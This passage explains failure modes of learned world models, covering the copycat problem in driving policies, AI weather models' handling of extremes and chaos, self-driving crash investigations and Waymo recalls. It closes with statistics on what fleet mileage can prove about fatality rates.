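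Suppose a driver is always either holding speed or braking and switches between the two once every ten seconds. A policy that chooses an action ten times a second and always repeats the driver's last one matches a recording of the driver 99% of the time. It errs only at the switches, when the driver is reacting to something. Each error in the recording lasts a tenth of a second, because the next input includes the driver's new action. When the policy drives the car, the last action is its own, so a policy that only copies would never start to brake.

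Real policies have a milder form of this fault, known as the copycat or inertia problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a report from a group that publishes open driving models, explains that a policy can predict most future speeds in ordinary driving by extrapolating the current one, but then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the camera images hardly changed a planner's scores on nuScenes, because the car's own motion was enough to predict its recorded path. Giving a policy more information can also make it drive worse. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which policies learned to rely on a brake-indicator light, which comes on because the driver is already braking.

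This fault can occur even if the encoder captures the relevant information. A probe might detect the slowing car in the representation while the policy ignores it and relies on the speedometer reading.

One remedy is to hide the car's own motion from the policy in some training examples, so that it has to use the scene. Guo and colleagues list two planners that use this method or a related one, which removes the vehicle in front. KE:SAI instead changes the order of training. The network first learns to recognise roads and objects from camera images. In the second stage, it learns to drive and also receives the current speed. It receives target points, which mark the intended route up to 80 metres ahead, only in the third stage. These points offer another shortcut, since a policy can steer towards them without using the camera images. Even in this stage, training hides each of the three points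 91% of the time, so about 75% of the examples have none ($0.91^3 \approx 0.75$).

With the same compute, adding the target points late worked better than supplying them from the start. This comparison doesn't show how much a late speed input helps. Giving the policy its speed late ensures the network can recognise a slowing car before the shortcut becomes available, but the planner may still learn to prefer the shortcut afterwards.

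The finished policy scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 in a closed-loop test with the AlpaSim simulator. Such a test is much harder to pass by copying than a comparison with recorded driving, but an overall score doesn't show how quickly a policy brakes. A direct test would make the car ahead slow down in the simulator, vary only the policy's starting speed, and measure how long the policy takes to react.

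## Weather forecasting: extremes and sensitive dependence

Weather forecasters have checked their predictions against measurements every day for decades, which makes weather the best-measured case of learned prediction in a chaotic system. As in driving, rare extremes cause much of the harm but barely affect the average score. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations.

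An AI weather model is a world model without actions. It takes the present state of the atmosphere (temperature, wind, pressure and so on, often at points about 25 kilometres apart) and predicts the state at a later time, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. Most of these models learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. They are usually compared with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF runs one high-resolution forecast, HRES, and an ensemble of 50 more from slightly different starting states.

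### A storm that goes north or south

Suppose a cyclone is equally likely to pass over either of two towns 200 kilometres apart. The pressure at its centre is 950 hectopascals (hPa), compared with 1,010 hPa in the surrounding air. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm. We assume in the table that the drop in pressure fades with distance from the centre along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 kilometres.

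| Place | Storm goes north | Storm goes south | Best squared-error forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern town | 950 hPa | 1,002 hPa | 976 hPa |
| Halfway point | 974 hPa | 974 hPa | 974 hPa |
| Southern town | 1,002 hPa | 950 hPa | 976 hPa |

As with the child at the kerb, training on squared error leads a model to forecast the average of the two outcomes. On a map, that average is a single broad, weak storm centred between the towns, which is something that never happens. The forecast for each town is 26 hPa wrong whichever way the storm goes, so its expected squared error is 676. A forecast of a full-strength storm heading north would be perfect half the time and 52 hPa wrong the other half, with an expected squared error of 1,352. Training therefore favours the weak storm by a factor of two. (If the towns were 600 kilometres apart, the average would show two storms, each half as deep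 as the real one.)

Typhoon Bualoi in 2025 was a real case of this kind. At intermediate lead times, the storm positions in ECMWF's ensemble split into distinct clusters, and Chalumeau and colleagues point out that an average position can't represent them.

### Training on the whole spread

An ensemble avoids the problem because each of its members is a complete forecast. In the example, about 25 of 50 members would send the storm north and 25 south, all at full strength. A learned model can produce such an ensemble, but its loss has to reward the right spread. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is what happens, then

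$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

The first term penalises draws far from the outcome, and the second gives credit for draws that differ from each other. For the northern town, the blurred forecast of 976 hPa scores 26, and a forecast that always picks one of the two pressures also scores 26 on average. A forecast that draws 950 half the time and 1,002 the other half scores $26 - 13 = 13$. The loss is now lowest for the forecast with the right odds.

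*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) explains that this kind of training counteracted blurring in ECMWF's AI ensemble because the model no longer had to average uncertain outcomes together. Google DeepMind's FGN, the model behind its WeatherNext 2 forecasts, also trains on CRPS. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, gets its spread from diffusion instead, like the driving video models described earlier.

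FGN's loss scores each place and each variable separately, so it can miss unrealistic combinations of them. If a storm will hit one of two towns, an ensemble could give each town the right odds and still contain members in which the storm hits both or neither. Chalumeau and colleagues checked for a related mismatch between wind and pressure, which should vary together in a cyclone. FGN and GenCast reproduced the relationship found in ECMWF's analyses after the researchers removed overall differences in wind strength and pressure.

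### Tiny errors that grow too slowly

An ensemble is useful only if its members diverge at the right speed. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, and ICON, a physics-based model. They ran each model from slightly different starting states and measured how quickly the predicted winds diverged. In one set of runs, the starting differences were about as large as the real uncertainty in the starting data, and in another they were a thousand times smaller.

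Suppose that errors doubled every two days whatever their size. Starting with errors a thousand times smaller would then add about 20 days of useful forecasts, and better instruments could extend the forecasts indefinitely. Physics-based simulations behave differently. Tiny errors grow much faster than large ones, first in storm clouds and then over larger and larger distances. Each improvement in the starting data therefore gains less time than the one before, and the total gain has a limit. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. (The doubling map in the earlier section on chaos lacks it, because its errors always double at the same rate.)

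ICON showed the fast early error growth, but Pangu-Weather didn't. LMU Munich concluded that the AI model would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. Selz and Craig then tested more models in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026), and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no accelerated error growth, and in the rest, tiny errors grew quickly only because of numerical noise.

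Chen and colleagues examined four newer models that generate their own spread. At scales of about 4,000 kilometres, the spread grew realistically. At about 400 kilometres, one model (NeuralGCM-ENS) started with less than a tenth of the physics ensemble's spread and never reached the same level. The other three started with about as much spread as the physics ensemble, whose spread was already at its maximum at that scale, so this part of the test couldn't show whether they would amplify smaller errors correctly.

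*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training data, rather than averaging under squared error, explain why neural networks can miss the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny errors. The study used Lorenz 96, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables, which represent large weather systems, interact with 256 fast ones. All the networks had the same architecture and squared-error loss. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval did show it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

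Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It has four separate networks that predict in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Used alone, the 24-hour network made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the fast early growth. The 1-hour network showed something like it but was skilful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one with Lorenz 96, because the 1-hour network must run 24 times to cover a day, which gives its own errors more chances to accumulate.

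Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI models forecast large-scale weather so well partly because their training data leave out the small, fast processes that make errors grow. The models learn the average effect of those processes without tracking them. This supports, in practice, the abstraction argument that most small details can be dropped. The omission also does little harm to today's forecasts, because errors of realistic size grow at similar rates in AI and physics models. But it would mislead anyone who used such a model to estimate how much better instruments would improve forecasts.

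### Deleting the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how well an AI weather model forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, from scratch five times on each of five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015. They tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023. They counted a storm in ERA5 as Category 5 if its central pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. To remove Category 3 to 5 storms from the training data, they deleted every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics.

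| Category 3 to 5 cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All kept | Strengthened, though somewhat too little |
| All kept, with an equal amount of other data deleted | About the same |
| All deleted | Barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Deleted only in the western Pacific, or only in the North Atlantic | Strengthened in the affected ocean, often to well below 970 hPa |

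Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how dangerous the failure could be. Its winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour within a day. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong cyclones reached Category 5. The models trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa throughout the five days. An emergency planner relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, and nothing in them would have indicated that they were unreliable.

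Starting the forecast later, when the input already contained a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, didn't solve the problem. The model predicted that the storm would weaken towards strengths it had seen in training. The input included the storm's strength, so better observations would not have helped.

The problem did not show up in the usual scores either. The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

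The results were more encouraging when strong cyclones were deleted from only one ocean. The model could apply some of what it learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, although its input implicitly encodes location. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the model trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as the model trained on all the data. This test was easier than deleting strong cyclones everywhere. The western Pacific supplied about half of the examples deleted in that case and the North Atlantic only about 9%, so many strong cyclones remained in the training data.

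Transfer seems to depend on the mechanism that drives a storm rather than on its pressure. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms from higher latitudes with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Higher-latitude storms get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

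Sun and colleagues tested one model that gives a single forecast, and one type of extreme. They expect other models to share the weakness because those models learn in the same basic way, but call the wider implications speculative. One possible remedy is to generate the storms missing from the training data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model turned it into a storm with a path like Hurricane Sandy's (2012) and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Their suggested uses for such storms include training models.

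### Record heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather provides a similar test without anyone deleting data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases from 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place on land exceeded every value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. (One heatwave can account for many of these, because each grid point and time counts separately.)

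Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, three AI models that each give a single forecast. The AI models generally did better on ordinary weather, apart from Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. On record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme values in the training data.

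Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison sets AI forecasts, which are averages, against HRES, which simulates one physically possible course of events. If a researcher selects the hottest outcomes afterwards, even a perfect average will look too cool. In the records that Wessel and colleagues examined, HRES was above the average of its own ensemble more than 80% of the time, although both come from the same physics.

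This objection is right about averaging, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues also selected cases based on the forecasts instead of the outcomes, using only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES still had the smaller errors, though this sample was much smaller than the full set of records. An ideal average would have the smallest expected squared error in any group of cases chosen from the forecasts alone, so GraphCast must have fallen short of that ideal.

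Wessel and colleagues then compared ensembles with one another, using heat over land in 2022. Their October 2026 study is the newest broad verification of record-heat forecasts. The table shows the results for records. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it did not.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member | Observed records per forecast record, 3 days ahead |
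|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast (operational version) | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The ideal value in the last column is 1. The physics ensemble predicted too few records before statistical correction and too many after it. Both AI ensembles predicted close to the right number. The corrected physics ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, which shows that an ensemble can lower its miss rate partly by spreading its forecasts more widely. The AI models still had clearly better Brier scores, which penalise excessive spread.

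The choice of reference data affects these results. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The table uses the operational analysis, which the two AI models had also used for their final training. Against ERA5, their advantage over the physics model was inconsistent. Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models again did better. Even so, 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. This is probably partly because a forecast for a grid cell can't capture every local hot spot.

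AI models can predict record heat but failed badly on unseen cyclones, and the two tests differed in how new the events were. A record for one place and month may be ordinary weather somewhere else, and the cyclone experiment showed that a model can learn from similar events in other regions. Deleting strong cyclones everywhere from the training data left the model nothing similar to learn from. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out a failure to extrapolate, and they tested only one year and one variable. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to face the same difficulty because those models train on the same history, and Physics World reports that the group is now testing them.

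### Two hurricane seasons

Hurricane forecasts are the clearest success, and forecasters have tested them in real time. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a paper in Nature on its WeatherNext model. On average, the model's three-day cyclone forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain the company compares to about a decade of progress in meteorology. The company also reports the best accuracy to date for a storm's path, strength and wind structure.

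The 2026 season supports much of this. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than any other publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Through September 6, it also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official path forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and roughly matched them on strength. The official forecasts are hard to beat because the center's forecasters can consult many models, including DeepMind's.

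In October, Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2 storm. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Panhandle from the start. Isaias was the Atlantic's first hurricane of the season, so the Atlantic results up to September came only from weaker storms and couldn't test how well the model predicts the strength of a major hurricane there.

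Chalumeau and colleagues ran a broader test on 178 cyclones from around the world. For 41 storms from 2025, they compared how much probability each ensemble assigned to the storm's actual position. FGN did better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of the storms, and GenCast did better for 78%. FGN also placed the regions of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

Both AI models still underestimated peak winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within about 10% of the reference. The training data may be the cause, because ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and the AI models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses. The AI models' underestimate is compatible with the good strength forecasts in 2026, because it comes from a different season and measures the average bias in the strongest wind on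 a map, not the error relative to human forecasters.

### From storms to streets

Changing the training objective has largely fixed the blurring, but not the losses that come from the data. Sun and colleagues made the model stop forecasting strong cyclones by changing only its training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues made the butterfly effect appear and disappear in the same way. Forecast peak winds remain too weak in models with probabilistic objectives, which also points to the data as the cause.

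The fix for blurred forecasts should also work for driving, because the same arithmetic applies to a child who may step off a kerb as to a storm that may turn north. A developer can train the forecaster on a score that rewards correct probabilities, then draw many possible futures from it. Rare outcomes require many draws, though. An outcome with a probability of 10% appears at least once in 99.5% of 50-member ensembles, while one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in only about 5% of them. A car may need to slow down for the rarer outcome too, and it has a fraction of a second to compute a forecast that a weather centre can spend minutes on.

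Checking the probabilities is also harder for driving than for weather. Wessel and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of local heat records from a single year. The weather archive includes the most damaging storms, while ordinary driving data have the survivorship bias described earlier. Unlike a cyclone, which is unaffected by its forecast, pedestrians also react to the car.

The cyclone experiment gives some reason to expect that a car could learn about children running into the road in one city from recordings made in another. It also suggests that thousands of recordings of adults at marked crossings may do little to help predict a child who chases a ball, even though both involve a person stepping off a kerb.

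Weather forecasting provides almost no evidence about whether a latent-prediction model would encode the child at all. Meteorologists choose the variables a weather model predicts, and the loss covers all of them at every grid point, so the model can't drop one from its targets.

Chaos is probably less of a problem for a car's world model, which predicts only a few seconds ahead. But weather models can leave out small, fast processes because their users mostly want to know about large, slow ones, such as the path of a storm. On a street, a small, fast event, such as a pedestrian's foot leaving the kerb, may matter most.

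## Self-driving cars on public roads: crashes, recalls and fleet statistics

The public evidence on self-driving cars consists of a few crash investigations, the recall reports that companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and crash counts, whereas weather forecasters can check their predictions against millions of measurements. A crash investigator usually has the car's log, which lists what the car detected, what it predicted and what it did. Investigators can learn from the log that a car detected a hazard and drove on, which is a fault of action, but not what the training data contained or whether a network encoded a fact that never reached its output.

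These cars combine several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, learned networks, hand-written rules and human supervisors, rather than running on a single predictive world model. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), for example, an executive at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls a mix of sensors indispensable. A crash therefore can't show by itself that a predictive training objective was at fault. Showing that would require a comparison in which only the objective changed, as in the laboratory tests with dots and simple games.

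### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was travelling at about 44 mph (20 metres per second). Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

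| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
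| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, and the sensors kept detecting her, but the software failed to predict her path because of how it combined those detections. It predicted each object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

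Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions. Without them, it couldn't tell that the object was moving sideways.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing outside crosswalks.

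Another problem was that Uber's software delayed emergency braking, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

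Within those limits, a car at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. Based on the speeds in the log, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, so a correct forecast then would have left just enough room to stop, ignoring any brake delay. When the software detected the emergency 1.3 seconds later, only about 22 metres remained.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

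At least two of the four faults contributed to this crash. The first resembles an encoding fault, because the sensors captured the woman's movement but the description passed to the forecaster omitted it. It differs in that a programmer's rule, rather than a training objective, removed the information. The second, a fault of action, was the one-second delay and the decision not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable.

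The record doesn't settle the other two. The repeated changes of label suggest that the classifier had learned little about people pushing bicycles at night, but the log doesn't show what was in its training data. The software generated several possible paths for each classified object, but the NTSB's timeline lists only one at a time, without probabilities. It is therefore unclear whether the forecaster considered a crossing path and gave it too little weight.

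The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, not any of these faults. The operator looked down towards a phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

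### San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and a law firm to review how the company had dealt with regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because, according to the DMV, Cruise did not disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed both reviews and describes the published version of Exponent's 86-page analysis as redacted (Koopman, 2024).

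According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other car hit her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three later errors: the Cruise car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

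The car treated the collision as a side impact. Drivers should usually clear the lane after a side impact, so pulling over was a sensible response to what the car had recorded. The main fault in the dragging was therefore closest to an encoding fault, because the planner's representation of the street did not include the person under the car.

But the car had been tracking that person moments earlier. A system that kept track of people after losing sight of them would have had evidence that she might be nearby. The video models in the earlier hidden-object tests did little better than chance at a similar task. The design of the car's response was also at fault, in the sense that a planner could have avoided dragging her without knowing where she was. It could have kept the car still after any collision near a person it had just lost track of.

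The record supports fewer conclusions about the first impact. The Cruise car accurately tracked the pedestrian and a nearby car, but that doesn't establish that it forecast a collision between them, or that it could have slowed in time if it had. The three errors Exponent identified also don't show whether the perception system had ever trained on a person lying under a car, or whether the forecaster had averaged several outcomes.

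### Waymo in 2026: floodwater and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

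This is the clearest fault of action in the record, because the car detected the hazard and didn't stop. Waymo calls the flooded stretch itself untraversable, but describes what the car detected only as "potentially untraversable" water. Some doubt remains because Waymo doesn't give the probability that the car assigned to the danger. Driving on was plainly the wrong decision if the car put the chance of dangerously deep water at 60%, but if it put the chance at 0.1%, the estimate was probably the bigger mistake. Waymo also left blank the space on the recall form for describing the cause.

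While it worked on a final remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These measures didn't improve how well the cars assessed water.

In June, Waymo decided on a second recall, covering 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two sets of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs that marked closed ramps. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs, so the fault came before any decision about how to respond. The filing does not show whether the fault lay in the data or the encoding.

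On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars had put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a fault of action and the second a fault of data or encoding, but the filing doesn't separate them. The software update addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and making a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one.

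Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May incidents and began to resume it on June 25, but the problem recurred. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a different freeway. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, effective November 11. The department called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo said that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

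The November incidents are strong evidence that the June update was incomplete, but they don't show what it lacked. The cars may have learned to recognise cone layouts like the ones in May and then encountered a different one. Or they may have recognised the closure but given priority to another danger. In the first case Waymo would need better data or training, and in the second it would need to change how the planner weighs risks.

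Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that two more recalls followed within days, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

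If a car stops for an officer and then moves off too soon, it has probably detected something, but it may not have interpreted the signal correctly. An earlier recall over school buses has the same ambiguity. In September 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Someone watching from the pavement couldn't tell whether the car failed to detect that the arm was still out, predicted that no more children would cross, or detected the extended arm and drove on anyway.

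The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes an official review, opened on November 6, 2026, of whether the school-bus update worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had fully deployed the update. This is worrying but doesn't yet prove that the update failed, because the faulty software had been on the road for only about three months before the update, and nearly a year had passed since. Even a successful update could leave most incidents in the later period, so the review needs to compare the number of incidents with the number of stopped buses the cars encountered.

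### Fewer injuries over 271 million miles

The fleet's overall injury record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's calculation that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) adds that the calculation covers 271 million driverless miles and that the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists.

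These figures imply about 1,030 injury crashes for human drivers over that distance and 185 for Waymo, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The random error in a count of 185 is about 27 either way at the 95% level, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%.

The human benchmark is a greater source of uncertainty. Waymo produced the analysis itself, and any such comparison requires an estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same roads, including unreported crashes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports the study's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

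A fleet can have an excellent injury record even if its cars sometimes drive between cones into construction zones. Many injuries happen in ordinary situations, such as when a driver looks at a phone in slow traffic, and a car that never gets distracted avoids many of them. The recall incidents hardly affect the injury count because the flood incident injured nobody and Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents or the November construction-zone incidents.

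The 82% also reflects the combined effect of the sensors, the software, the maps, and Waymo's decisions about where and when its cars drive, so it can't be attributed to any one of them. Neither a crash nor a good safety record therefore shows whether a predictive objective is safe.

### What a record without deaths can prove

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to learn anything about them. Suppose that deaths happen independently at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is

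$$r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The rate $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a record without deaths would have been less than 5% likely.

Uber's test cars had covered the route of the fatal Tempe crash about 50,000 times. The route was an 11.2-mile loop, so they had driven about 560,000 miles on it. If the software had driven all of those miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would have been about 540 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States average about 1.2. Uber could not have ruled out from this record that its cars were hundreds of times deadlier than ordinary drivers.

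A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than the human average, because $3/250$ million is 1.2 per 100 million. Waymo's total of 271 million miles is slightly above that. The table gives the upper bound on the death rate over that distance for different numbers of deaths. The bounds for one or more deaths come from the same method, using the probability of seeing that number or fewer.

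| Deaths in 271 million miles | 95% upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 |

A single death raises the bound above the human average. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the human average includes deaths in crashes where one driver was blameless, so a fair comparison must apply the same rule to both. The national average is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes rural roads and types of driving that Waymo doesn't do.

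A much safer fleet could easily fail this test. If Waymo's cars reduced deaths by 82%, the same as their reduction in injury crashes, we would expect about 0.6 deaths in 271 million miles, and the chance of at least one would be 44%. Demonstrating a reduction that large would take about 1.4 billion miles without a death.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for cars that run the same software. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. If failures come in groups, the rule bounds the number of groups rather than failures, so 271 million miles provide less evidence than they would if failures were independent.

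Software updates cause a similar problem, because a new version may behave differently in situations that the old one handled well. Miles driven with the old version are therefore only indirect evidence about the new one. A company that updates its software every few weeks may never drive 250 million miles with a single version.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, which affects both testing and training. These events also depend on many variables at once, such as the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, the shape of the road and the weather. Two dangerous situations may therefore have little in common, so a few examples don't cover the rest.

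A count of $k$ random events has a typical error of about $\sqrt{k}$, so measuring a rate to within 10% takes about 100 events. At the human average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive more than 8 billion miles to record 100 deaths.

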